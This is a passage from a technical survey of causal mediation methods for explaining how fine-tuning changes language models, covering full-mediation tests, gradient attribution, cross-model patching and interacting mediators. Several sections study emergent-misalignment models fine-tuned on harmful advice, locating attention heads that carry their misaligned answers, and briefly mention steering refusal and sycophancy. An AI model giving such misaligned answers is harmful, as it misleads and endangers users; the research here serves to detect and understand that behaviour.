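where $X$ describes the prompt. Huber, Kloiber and Lafférs (2026), in *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms*, show what this condition does and does not establish. If the treatment is random and changes the mediators, the condition holds exactly when two things are true together: there is no direct effect, and nothing unmeasured influences both the mediators and the outcome. (They also assume that effects do not cancel exactly.) A rejection does not show which of the two has failed.

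Confounding alone can cause a rejection, even when the latents carry the whole effect. Suppose that provocative prompts raise both the persona latent and misalignment. Among rows where the latent equals 3, the base model's rows will come from more provocative prompts, because the fine-tuned model reaches 3 on ordinary ones. The two models will then differ in behaviour even if fine-tuning has no direct effect.

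To carry out the test, Huber and colleagues estimate the remaining difference between treated and untreated rows with the same mediators and background, $\Delta(m,x) = E[Y\mid m,x,T=1] - E[Y\mid m,x,T=0]$, and test whether

$$\theta = E[\Delta^2] + E[\Delta]$$

is zero. They use flexible regressions fitted on separate parts of the data. In 1,000 simulations, the test wrongly rejected full mediation about 5% of the time, as it should. When a fifth of the total effect was direct, it rejected in 21% of runs with 1,000 observations and in 84% with 4,000. A few hundred prompts would therefore often miss a direct effect of that size. The formula also has a blind spot, because $\theta$ is zero if $\Delta$ is −1 everywhere. It is worth repeating the test with the outcome in different units.

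They also applied the test to a trial of therapy for depressed mothers in Pakistan. The therapy had increased the mothers' control over household finances seven years later. The proposed mediators were having a grandmother in the home and a better relationship with the husband. The test rejected the joint hypothesis for the two mediators (p = 0.013), so either the therapy also worked in other ways or something unmeasured affected both the mediators and the outcome.

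For language models, the test is expected to reject because fine-tuning usually changes later layers too, so the interval for the direct effect is again more informative than whether the test rejects. The test also can't distinguish a mediator from its copy. In the five-latent example, adjusting for the persona latent leaves a direct effect of 5 points, and adjusting for the copy leaves 5.5. A regression would therefore attribute 63% of the total effect to the copy, which mediates none of it.

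### When the activations reveal the model

Passing the test can be even less informative than failing it. If the latents identify with certainty which model produced a row, $T$ adds no information once we know $M$, so the full-mediation condition holds whatever the mechanism. A long list of changed latents that identifies the model would therefore pass even if none of them influenced behaviour.

Small changes in the latents are enough for this to happen. Suppose that fine-tuning shifts 100 independent latents by half a standard deviation each. We could identify the model correctly only 60% of the time from any one of them, but 99.4% of the time from all 100 together. The test needs rows from both models with similar latents, and there would be hardly any. Huber and colleagues discard observations whose estimated probability of treatment is below 5% or above 95%, to avoid giving a few of them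 enormous weights. In this example, that would remove 97% of the data. The weights in Bo and colleagues' estimator have the same weakness, because they depend on the odds of each treatment given the mediators.

The test for individual mediators has a related weakness. It relies on variation within each model, as Baron and Kenny's $b$ does, so a latent that is always off in the base model and always on in the fine-tuned one will probably fail it.

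A simple check is to train a classifier to identify the model from the chosen latents and measure its accuracy on new prompts. If the classifier is nearly always right, neither test can provide much evidence. Using fewer latents helps with the full-mediation test but leaves more confounding. Intervention avoids this trade-off because it directly creates the missing combinations of model and feature.

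### Observational scores and intervention effects

Even with perfect overlap and unlimited prompts, recorded activations may not determine what an intervention would do. Guo, Li and Chen prove this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (October 2026). Their simplest example has two internal quantities that are always equal, $H = (x, x)$, and an output that depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a slope of 1, but changing the first alone does not change the output.

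Ordinary prompts show how a model responds only along the directions in which its activations naturally vary. If a function fits the observed outputs, adding a linear term that is zero along all those directions gives another function that fits equally well. The two functions respond differently to an intervention that moves activations outside those directions. Correlations, rank tests, lasso slopes and every other score computed from the same observations are identical for both functions, even though the intervention's effect could have any size or sign.

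This matters because the interventions in Guo and colleagues' experiments went outside the natural variation. They compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Eleven points can vary along at most ten directions, and almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside the span of those directions. More prompts would cover more directions, but strongly correlated latents would still be hard to separate.

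A language model's function is not actually unknown, however, and its gradient supplies the missing information. For an intervention that adds $\Delta(H)$ to the activations, the first-order effect on an output $F$ is

$$\alpha = E\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution. One backward pass per prompt, the same computation that training uses, gives the gradient for all latents at once. They then split the gap between $\alpha$ and the change that a regression predicts, $\rho$, into three parts:

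$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit–gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual arises when the output responds nonlinearly, so the slope across prompts differs from the average local slope. The omitted-variable term is the influence of other activations that vary with the latent, as in the example with two equal quantities. The covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity are correlated across prompts. This can happen when ablating a latent, because the edit is larger where the latent is more active.

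The experiments used GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals and simple addition. Guo and colleagues selected latents on 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755. Their main selection method was an importance test that allows for dependence between latents, with Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure to control false discoveries. The gap was very large:

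| | Regression | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted effect relative to the actual effect of a small steering step (medians by model) | 130 to 400 times too large | Almost exactly right |
| Correct sign for ablating one latent, when the effect was not zero | 17% to 35% | 91% to 97% |
| Ranked first the latent with the largest steering effect | 1 of 28 cases | 16 of 28 cases |

The steering effects in the last row come from a larger step, equal to the latent's maximum observed activation. The importance test ranked the right latent first in 3 of the 28 cases, so accounting for dependence and controlling false discoveries did not solve the problem. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the latents the test selected had a measurable gradient effect when ablated, although the regression predicted almost none. Nearly all of these latents were inactive at the final token, the only token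 used in the regression.

For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that the importance test ranked first hardly changed this probability, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but on new prompts, ablating sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger effects than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank test or regression slope, for every model and task. The gradient sets also did better on average than sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models.

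The gradient describes only small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a latent's maximum activation, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most latents. They also measured the probability of a fixed answer, so the results may not carry over to freely generated text.

The same calculation can rank candidate mediators, because it supplies the sensitivity that a ranking by change alone ignores. The relevant edit is the change that fine-tuning made to latent $k$, summed over the tokens $t$ of a prompt:

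$$\widehat{IE}_k = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_t \big(z_{k,t}(h_1) - z_{k,t}(h_0)\big)\, d_k^\top \nabla_{h_t} F$$

Here $z_{k,t}(h_0)$ and $z_{k,t}(h_1)$ are the latent's activations in the base and fine-tuned models, and $d_k$ is its decoder direction. The score approximates the pure indirect effect when computed with the base model's gradient, and the total indirect effect when computed with the fine-tuned model's gradient. The score is zero for the copy latent, whereas regression on a modest sample cannot guarantee this.

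Guo and colleagues did not test this use. They and Enkhbayar studied single models. Zhong and colleagues used text embeddings, and Lin and Huber and colleagues used data on people. None of them ran the whole sequence of listing changed latents, selecting mediators and testing for full mediation on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Until someone does, the gradient score is the better way to decide which latents to test first by intervention, and the regressions are most useful as a second check.

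## Measuring mediation by swapping activations: patching and causal tracing

Cross-model patching measures the two mixed cells directly, by copying a latent's value from one model into the other while both read the same text. Prompt content can no longer confound the result, because the researcher sets the latent's value regardless of the prompt. The method works only if the copied value means the same thing in both models and the mixed model still functions as a language model.

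### How to swap one latent

The researcher needs a dictionary that covers both models at some layer, such as a frozen autoencoder from the base model. Giving the base model a latent's fine-tuned values then takes five steps:

1. Run both models on the same text and record the activations $h_0$ (base) and $h_1$ (fine-tuned) at that layer for every token.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the shared dictionary to get the latent's two values, $z_k(h_0)$ and $z_k(h_1)$.
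3. Run the base model again and replace only this latent's contribution at each token:
$$h_0' = h_0 + \big(z_k(h_1) - z_k(h_0)\big)\,d_k$$
4. Let the base model's own later layers compute the rest from $h_0'$.
5. Measure the outcome and subtract that of the intact base model.

The reverse swap starts from $h_1$, subtracts the same difference and runs the fine-tuned model's later layers on the result. If the latent is 0.5 in the base model and 4.5 in the fine-tuned one, the swaps add $4d_k$ to the base model's activation and subtract $4d_k$ from the fine-tuned model's.

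Adding a difference preserves the autoencoder's reconstruction error, which is the part of the activation it fails to capture. A more obvious method is to change the latent, decode all the latents and feed the result to the later layers. This also removes the reconstruction error, so the output would change even if the latent had the same value in both models.

The edit also leaves the other latents' contributions unchanged, although their directions may overlap with $d_k$. Re-encoding $h_0'$ shows whether the latent now has roughly its intended value and whether other latents' values have changed too. A crosscoder latent has a separate direction in each model, so the edit becomes $z_k(h_1)\,d_k^{\,1} - z_k(h_0)\,d_k^{\,0}$.

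Two ordinary runs and two patched runs fill all four cells. With the rates from the earlier worked example, they are:

| Model that runs | Source of the latent's values | Cell | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | $Y(0,M(0))$ | 2% |
| Base | Fine-tuned | $Y(0,M(1))$ | 12% |
| Fine-tuned | Base | $Y(1,M(0))$ | 10% |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | $Y(1,M(1))$ | 40% |

Patching fine-tuned values into the base model gives the pure indirect effect, 12 − 2 = 10 points. Patching base values into the fine-tuned model gives the total indirect effect, 40 − 10 = 30 points. Patching in only one direction measures only one of these effects, so it cannot estimate the mediated interaction.

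During free generation, the patched model soon generates text that neither intact model would have produced. Both models then have to process each new token so that the donor can supply a value for the current text. The fine-tuned model therefore computes its value while processing the patched model's answer. If the latent rises partly because the fine-tuned model processes its own harmful words, the swap leaves out that part of the rise.

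### Causal tracing and ordinary activation patching

Most patching experiments use one model and two inputs. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing in 2022 to find where a model recalls facts. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", then runs it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer answers "Paris". A third run keeps the noise but restores the activation from the first run at one layer and token. If the noise lowers the probability of "Paris" from 80% to 5% and restoring the activation raises it to 30%, restoring it recovers 25 of the 75 percentage points lost.

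Ordinary activation patching uses a second meaningful prompt, such as one about the Colosseum, instead of noise. *PatchLens* notes that researchers usually repeat the swap across many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts.

| Method | Treatment | Mediator | Reference values | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Clean prompt instead of a noisy one | Activation at one layer and token | Clean prompt, same model | How much of the answer one clean activation restores |
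| Ordinary activation patching | One prompt instead of another | Any chosen activation | Other prompt, same model | Indirect effect of the change of prompt |
| Cross-model patching into the base model | Fine-tuning | Latent, head or layer | Fine-tuned model, same text | Pure indirect effect of fine-tuning |
| Cross-model patching into the fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning | Latent, head or layer | Base model, same text | Total indirect effect of fine-tuning |

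Causal tracing and ordinary patching use the same weights in every run, so they locate where a model processes a prompt. A researcher could trace the base and fine-tuned models separately and compare the two maps, but the maps can look nearly identical even when behaviour has changed considerably, as happened in the study that introduced cross-model patching.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

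Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a simple memory task in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. The model reads a list of what is in seven boxes, beginning "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and has to complete "Box F contains the". Llama-7B got 66% of 500 such tasks right. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, got 82% right, although their training data had nothing to do with boxes.

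Ordinary patching between prompts identified 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could reproduce the model's full accuracy when the outputs of all other heads were replaced by their averages. The same heads in the fine-tuned models reached 72% and 73% accuracy. Both fine-tuned models therefore solved the task largely with the original mechanism, and comparing which heads each model relied on would not have shown where the 16-point improvement came from.

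Prakash and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads in Llama-7B with those from a fine-tuned model run on the same input. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B's accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models, so the pure indirect effect of these heads was about equal to the total effect. Patching the heads that pass along the correct box's position also produced a large improvement.

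These two results add up to more than 100% because the groups of heads work in series, so their effects overlap. In the fine-tuned model, the fetching heads receive better information about position, and their outputs reflect it. Swapping a late component therefore also transfers whatever earlier components contributed to it. The experiment patched only into the base model, so it does not measure how much accuracy the fine-tuned models would lose if these heads returned to their base outputs.

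### Late layers that depend on early ones

The mediator can also be everything that one layer passes to the next. Zhou (2026) used this design in *Same Targets, Different Computation* on five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Zhou cut each model at about 60% of its depth, so that either lower part in a pair could feed either upper part.

To choose an outcome, Zhou let both models continue the same prompt until their preferred next tokens differed. The outcome at that position was the logit of the fine-tuned model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Averaged over the five pairs, replacing the base model's late layers with the fine-tuned ones had these effects:

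| Comparison | Logits | Mediation term |
|---|---|---|
| New late layers on base states | +0.759 | Natural direct effect |
| New late layers on fine-tuned states | +2.439 | Total direct effect |
| Difference | +1.680 | Mediated interaction |

The mediator here is the state entering the late layers, so a change in the late layers themselves belongs to the direct path. About 69% of what they contribute in the fine-tuned model depends on the changed states they receive. Testing them only in the fine-tuned model would therefore give an effect more than three times as large as their effect in the base model.

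Calculating the indirect effects requires one measurement beyond these three numbers: the change from giving fine-tuned states to the base model's late layers. This change is the pure indirect effect. If it were 1 logit, the total indirect effect would be 2.68 logits and the total effect 3.44. The total indirect effect is 1.68 logits larger than the pure indirect effect, whatever the size of the latter.

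A large direct effect can come with a small interaction. On mathematical prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, added 3.43 logits to the margin when they received the base model's states and 3.28 when they received OpenMath2's own. Across seven fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, tested on the same 1,400 mostly general prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to 2.20 for the final Tulu model.

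Those models differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the variation, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. Two sets of models learned to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON or reversed text. One set received ordinary instructions naming the format, and the other received invented codes such as "DAX". Learning the codes increased the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B, and it did so with all three training seeds in both models.

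The size of the interaction varied considerably. In Llama it was negative in all three models trained with ordinary instructions and in two of the three trained with codes. But the controlled comparison shows that two fine-tunes can teach the same answers while dividing the effect differently among the direct path, the indirect path and the interaction. A mediator found after one training method may therefore carry much less of the effect after another.

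### Five attention heads in three misaligned models

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* applies cross-model patching to harmful behaviour. Its three misaligned models are versions of Qwen2.5-3B fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

The researchers started with a direction at layer 23 that separated misaligned from aligned answers to 50 prompts. They patched each of 368 attention heads in earlier layers from the fine-tuned model into the base model, one at a time, and measured how far the layer 23 activation moved towards this direction. They kept the five heads with the largest effect in each of three models, and three heads were in the top five for all three.

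They then made the reverse swap during free generation, giving the fine-tuned models the base model's contributions from the five heads:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers, intact model | With five base heads | Total indirect effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 16.0 points (5.6 to 27.1) |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 38.2 points (25.7 to 50.0) |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 30.6 points (19.4 to 42.4) |

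Random sets of heads from the same layers had much smaller effects, and the share of coherent answers did not fall. If the base model gives almost no misaligned answers, the five heads account for about 41%, 75% and 73% of the three total effects.

The three models rank in a similar order on an internal measure when the heads are swapped into the base model. When all five heads were patched in together, the activation at layer 23 moved 22% of the way to its fine-tuned position for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. These percentages measure movement along a direction, so the interaction can't be calculated by subtracting them from the behavioural percentages.

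The researchers also swapped the three shared heads between the misaligned models and measured the margin between fixed answers. On average, heads from another model restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. This suggests that the heads function similarly in all three models, though each model comes from a single training run.

The behavioural test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each in every condition. That is enough to detect effects this large, but it gives little information about how much they vary between prompts. Attention heads are also coarse mediators, since each carries many features, and the result does not show which of those features matter.

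### A subspace that carries nearly the whole gain

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) patch individual directions in activation space, which is closer to patching single features. Their task has 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with gaps of up to 95 months. Llama-3.1-8B answers 36.3% of them correctly.

Earlier work had found that the model represents numbers as positions on circles. Todd and colleagues fine-tuned a small adapter (a set of added weights) with a loss that pushed 14 dimensions of layer 18 towards perfect circles for the starting month and the gap. The loss did not use the model's answers, but accuracy rose to 73.3%, about the same as after ordinary fine-tuning.

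The 14 dimensions look like the obvious mediators, because training acted on them directly. To test them, the researchers copied parts of the fine-tuned model's activation at layer 18 into the base model, at the final token of each question:

| Part copied into the base model | Accuracy | Share of the 37-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 0% |
| The 14 trained dimensions | 37.3% | 3% |
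| 64 random directions | 37.2% | 2% |
| The direction in which the models differ most | 49.2% | 35% |
| The 16 directions in which they differ most | 68.9% | 88% |
| The 64 directions in which they differ most | 73.0% | 99% |

At that layer and token, the dimensions that training targeted mediate almost none of the improvement. The 16 directions mainly encode the sum of the month's number and the gap. Replacing the fine-tuned model's values along them with the average for all questions with the same sum still gave 60.5% accuracy. Using the values from another question with the same gap gave only 13.8%, well below the base model. Perhaps the clearer representations of month and gap help earlier layers compute the sum, which then improves the answer.

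Todd and colleagues report that 16 directions recover 91% to 94% of the fine-tuned models' performance. This figure is a ratio of two accuracies, so it includes the 36.3% that the base model achieves unaided. The directions recover 82% of the improvement over the base model for ordinary fine-tuning and 88% for the circle-based method.

They also used the same questions to choose the directions and to test the swap, so the recovery may look slightly better than it would on new questions. The 64 directions are best understood as an upper limit on what a search at this position could find. They show that a small part of the activation is enough for nearly the whole gain, but a researcher would still have to break that part into interpretable features.

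### Behaviour that develops over a long answer

Flattery or a poetic style develops over many sentences, unlike a month, which is a single token. In *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) use pairs of contrasting inputs and long responses, such as verse and prose, to measure how strongly each attention head or other component mediates the contrast. They then steer the model using the strongest mediators.

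The experiments covered refusal, sycophancy and style in three language models. When only a small number of heads were used, steering worked better with heads chosen by this method than with heads chosen by probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a concept in activations. The treatment is still a contrast between inputs, so the method finds heads that handle verse and prose within one model. To study fine-tuning, a researcher could keep the long responses as fixed outcomes and take the activations from the base and fine-tuned models instead.

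Loos and Eberle measured long answers by free generation, swapping the stored representations of earlier tokens in both directions. They covered 12 fine-tuned behaviours in each of three models and sampled 20 answers per prompt. Their results fall into four groups, which correspond to large or small values of the two indirect effects:

| | Large total indirect effect | Small total indirect effect |
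|---|---|---|
| Large pure indirect effect | Answering in German, refusing, most misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama |
| Small pure indirect effect | Misalignment in Qwen when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | Extracting records, converting spelling to pronunciation |

For most behaviours, the stored representations either carried the change in both directions or carried little of it in either. The result for step-by-step reasoning in Llama is harder to interpret because the base model already reasons this way fairly often. Which group a behaviour falls into also depends on how the model was trained. Behaviours such as answering in German relied less on the stored representations when training used a higher learning rate or full fine-tuning.

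### Where an effect passes and where training put it

Activation patching identifies where an effect passes through a model, which may not be where training changed the weights. In Llama-7B, for example, the improvement carried by the fetching heads may have begun in earlier heads. *Weight Patching* distinguishes these locations by copying weights instead of activations. It replaces the weights of one head or neuron in the base model with their fine-tuned values, runs the model on an unchanged input, and measures how far an internal state moves towards the direction associated with following an instruction.

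In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model instructed to answer in capital letters, activation patching identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching identified mainly neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads in the fine-tuned model severely damaged its performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model had little effect. Restoring the early neurons had a much larger effect.

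The two sets are connected. When the researchers traced the inputs of the 20 highest-ranked heads back to earlier neurons, on average about half of those neurons were also on the list from weight patching. Across six instructions, the average overlap was 35%. Fine-tuning plausibly changes early neurons, whose altered signals then pass through the middle heads. The heads mediate the effect of fine-tuning even if their own weights hardly changed.

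This distinction matters for model editing. Peter Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that the layers where causal tracing located a fact did not predict where an edit would best change it. Similarly, in the month task, previous work had located the calculation of the sum at layer 18, but Todd and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer worked well only up to about layer 14. Adapters in those earlier layers raised accuracy on the first range of questions outside the training data from 28% to between 95% and 100%, while adapters in later layers barely helped.

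An edit upstream of a mediator can work by changing what reaches it, and an edit at the mediator can fail if other paths restore the behaviour. Patching can therefore suggest which activation to monitor or hold fixed, but finding the best place to retrain the model requires a separate test.

### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a separate run for every latent, prompt and direction. Testing 1,000 candidate latents on 44 prompts in both directions takes 88,000 patched runs, and sampling repeated answers adds more. Attribution patching replaces these runs with the gradient score from the end of the previous section, a linear estimate that needs only one backward pass per prompt in each direction. The rate of answers judged misaligned has no usable gradient, so the outcome has to be something like a log-probability margin.

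The estimate is poor when the outcome changes nonlinearly between the two values. Suppose the outcome is the probability of one fixed harmful token, with the four values from the worked example, and the latent changes its log-odds linearly. The gradient in the base model predicts a rise of 3.7 points (the actual rise is 10). The gradient in the fine-tuned model predicts a fall of 43 points (the actual fall is 30), which is more than the entire 38-point effect. Both predictions would be exact if the outcome were measured in log-odds.

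Gradients in deep networks can also change erratically from one input to the next. Loos and Eberle point to relevance propagation as a way to get better approximations. It replaces the ordinary rules for computing gradients with more stable ones.

*Weight Patching* compares the gradient shortcut with exact testing, although for swaps of weights instead of activations. In an 8-billion-parameter model, testing every neuron exactly took 5.6 days per analysis, while estimating the effects from gradients took five seconds. The two methods' lists of the top 1,000 neurons shared 53% of their neurons. The overlap was 80% in a 3-billion-parameter model and 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model. Attribution is therefore good enough to choose a few hundred latents for exact patching, but a latent's estimated effect should not be reported as its measured effect.

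### How a swap can mislead

Swapping activations between two models relies on the assumption that a direction means the same thing in both. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually changes them only a little. The assumption would fail for two models trained separately from scratch, even if they had the same architecture. Long fine-tuning could also rotate or stretch some directions, and a value copied into the original model's coordinates would then misrepresent the feature.

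Zhou tested for this by using half of the prompts to find the rotation that best aligned the two models' activations, then repeating the swap on the other half. The interaction was 1.609 logits without the rotation and 1.615 with it, so a general rotation was not producing the result, though the test cannot rule out a change confined to a few features. Zhou also checked that patching a model's own activations back into it left the output exactly unchanged, but this only shows that the code works.

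The mixed model can also enter a state that neither intact model would reach. When Loos and Eberle gave fine-tuned models the base model's representations of a whole conversation, 17% to 41% of the models' answers to one parsing task became endless repetition. A scoring program counts these answers as parsing failures, so the swap appears to remove the parsing skill when part of the drop comes from incoherent output. Reporting incoherent answers separately keeps them from inflating the total indirect effect.

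A less obvious sign of disruption is a patched result outside the range of the two intact models. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, expresses the effect of each swap as a share of the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, and notes that shares below 0% or above 100% fall outside this range. Such shares can reflect a real effect, as can a proportion mediated below 0% or above 100%, but disruption can also produce them. Swapping activations at fewer tokens or along fewer directions may help distinguish the two explanations.

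The choice of metric can change the measured size of an effect and sometimes hide it. Laubrock measures how well a model's answers separate true from false statements, using a score with a ceiling that depends on the number of statements. Once a model ranks nearly all of the statements correctly, a swap can slightly damage the model without lowering the score.

A margin between two tokens has a different weakness, because it depends on the token chosen for comparison. In the experiment with invented codes, Zhou at first used the base model's top-ranked alternative under each prompt. The alternatives for the two kinds of instruction matched in only 2 of 468 cases, so part of any difference could have come from the comparison token. Zhou switched to a shared comparison token before combining the results. Using only the correct token's logit reduced the increase in Qwen from 5.56 to 2.15 logits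 (interval 0.06 to 5.05) but hardly changed the result in Llama.

Where an experiment measures the outcome matters just as much. Zhou's main results come from the first token on which the models disagree, where the effect of fine-tuning is unusually visible. The interaction was 56% as large at random later disagreements, and only 3% as large when the same pair of tokens was scored before the models disagreed. An average over all the tokens in an answer would therefore be much smaller than 1.68 logits, although a few tokens can determine how the rest of the answer develops.

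Choosing which token positions to swap takes the same care. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI, and exchanged activations between each of two base models and its fine-tuned version at 12 depths. Fine-tuning had made the answers less accurate. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the tokens after the text, such as those of the question, transferred this change, but swapping them at the text itself did not. In earlier layers, activations at the text contributed to the transfer in one of the two models.

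The same pattern appeared when fine-tuning improved answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". By the middle layers, the tokens after the statement carried the improvement. In earlier layers, the statement's own tokens contributed in all four models tested, strongly in one. A latent patched only at the words of the text could therefore seem important in layer 6 but irrelevant in layer 20. For a new behaviour, it makes sense to swap the latent at every prompt token first, then separately at the user's words, the template tokens and the final token to see which carry the effect.

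## Handling features that interact or back each other up

The effects of two features measured separately may not add up to their combined effect. If either feature alone can sustain a harmful persona, removing one changes little, and a researcher who tests features one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the persona needs both features, removing either one eliminates it, and the researcher will attribute the whole effect to each.

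### Two pairs with the same joint effect

Suppose that the mediator in the worked example is really a pair of latents, A and B. Two quite different mechanisms could produce the same four misalignment rates (40%, 10%, 2% and 12%):

| Model that runs | Latents swapped in from the other model | Redundant pair | Pair that acts only together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | None | 40% | 40% |
| Fine-tuned | A only | 39% | 10% |
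| Fine-tuned | B only | 39% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned | A and B | 10% | 10% |
| Base | None | 2% | 2% |
| Base | A only | 11% | 2% |
| Base | B only | 11% | 2% |
| Base | A and B | 12% | 12% |

Each redundant latent has a total indirect effect of 1 point, although the pair together has a total indirect effect of 30 points. In the pair that acts only together, each latent has a total indirect effect of 30 points, so the two sum to 60 points, more than the 38-point total effect.

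The results are reversed in the base model, where each redundant latent produces 9 of the 10 points by itself and neither latent of the other pair produces any alone. Steering the base model with one latent at a time, as Wang and colleagues did, can therefore find redundant latents but would miss two latents that act only together.

The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the single effects is a cross-interaction:

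$$IE(A,B) = IE(A) + IE(B) + X(A,B)$$

In the fine-tuned model, $X$ is 30 − 1 − 1 = 28 points for the redundant pair and 30 − 30 − 30 = −30 points for the other pair. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves that larger sets follow the same pattern, with one extra term for every subset of two or more components. Ten latents have 1,013 such terms, and measuring latents one at a time reveals none of them.

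### Statistical answers for several mediators

The simplest solution is to treat all the mediators as one block. The block's indirect effect is 30 points in the fine-tuned model for both pairs, and we can measure it without knowing whether A affects B. However, we can't tell from this measurement which latent matters.

Path-specific effects are the most detailed alternative. If A lies in an earlier layer and feeds B, fine-tuning can reach the behaviour through A alone, through B alone, through A and then B, or through neither. The potential outcome then needs four settings, one for each path:

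$$Y\big(t_1,\; A(t_2),\; B(t_3, A(t_4))\big)$$

Switching all four settings from 0 to 1 turns the base model into the fine-tuned one, and each of the 24 possible orders gives a way to split the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* counts 32 effects, because each path's effect depends on how the other three are set. With three latents in a row, there are eight paths and 40,320 orders.

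Estimating most of these effects from data on people also requires an untestable assumption. If $t_2$ and $t_4$ differ, A has to take its treated value on one path and its untreated value on another in the same person. Only 8 of the 32 effects avoid this. In a network, a researcher can create this situation directly by path patching, which changes the value that A sends to B without changing what A sends elsewhere. The layers also determine the order of the latents within one pass through the model. The order is less clear during free generation, because a latent in a late layer can change the next word and so affect latents in early layers at the following token.

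The choice of split matters only if there are interactions. The same paper estimated that heavy drinking raised systolic blood pressure by 7.6 mmHg in a study of 1,275 Russian men. The part that went through a liver enzyme alone was between 2.9 and 3.1 mmHg in all eight versions, so any of the 24 splits would have led to the same conclusion. For the two invented pairs, the conclusion would depend almost entirely on the split chosen.

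Vansteelandt and Daniel avoid assumptions about order by replacing each individual's own mediator values with random draws. Let $G_t$ be a draw from A's values in model $t$, and $H_t$ an independent draw from B's. The interventional indirect effects are then

$$IE_A = E[Y(1,G_1,H_0)] - E[Y(1,G_0,H_0)]$$
$$IE_B = E[Y(1,G_1,H_1)] - E[Y(1,G_1,H_0)]$$

A third term covers the rest of the joint effect, which arises because the treatment changes how the two mediators vary together. Suppose both latents are always off in the base model, and fine-tuning turns both on for the same half of the prompts. The fine-tuned model gives 40% misaligned answers when both are on and 10% otherwise, so the joint effect is 25 − 10 = 15 points. Drawing each latent's state independently would turn both on for a quarter of the prompts, giving 17.5% misaligned answers. The effect through A is 0, the effect through B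 is 17.5 − 10 = 7.5 points, and the remaining 7.5 points come from the dependence between the latents.

If fine-tuning instead turned each latent on for a different half of the prompts, the joint effect would be zero. The formulas would still assign 7.5 points to B and −7.5 to the dependence between the latents, so reporting the single effects without the dependence term would be misleading. The split also depends on order, because the formulas shift A before B. Exchanging the labels would give A the 7.5 points and B none, even though the method doesn't require any assumption about which latent affects the other.

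The dependence term can be large in real data. Vansteelandt and Daniel analysed 29,580 women with breast cancer in northern England, where one-year survival was 2.8 percentage points higher in affluent areas. Two methods agreed that 1.3 points bypassed the measured mediators but divided the rest differently:

| Part of the difference in survival | Sequential analysis | Interventional effects |
|---|---|---|
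| Through age and stage at diagnosis | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Through treatment alone | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Through the dependence of treatment on age and stage | Not separated | 0.7 |

The sequential analysis assumes that stage comes before treatment and that the two have no unmeasured common cause. The interventional analysis needs neither assumption and attributes a quarter of the difference to the way treatment depended on stage. Among poorer women, those with advanced cancer were much less likely than those with earlier-stage cancer to have major surgery. This link was weaker among richer women.

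| Method | Assumption about order | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One block | None | Which mediator carries the effect |
| Path-specific effects | Known order | A single way to split the total |
| Interventional effects | None | Each prompt's own values, and a full division among single mediators |

For language models, it is natural to start with the block, since patching measures its effect exactly. Interventional effects are less attractive than in medicine, because patching can set each latent to the value it takes on the same prompt rather than to a random draw.

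### Self-repair and missed causes

Removing one component of a network can also make others contribute more, an effect called self-repair. The best-studied example comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, out of 144 in the model. Some of these, the name movers, copy the correct name to the output. The researchers discovered the importance of others, the backup name movers, only after removing the name movers.

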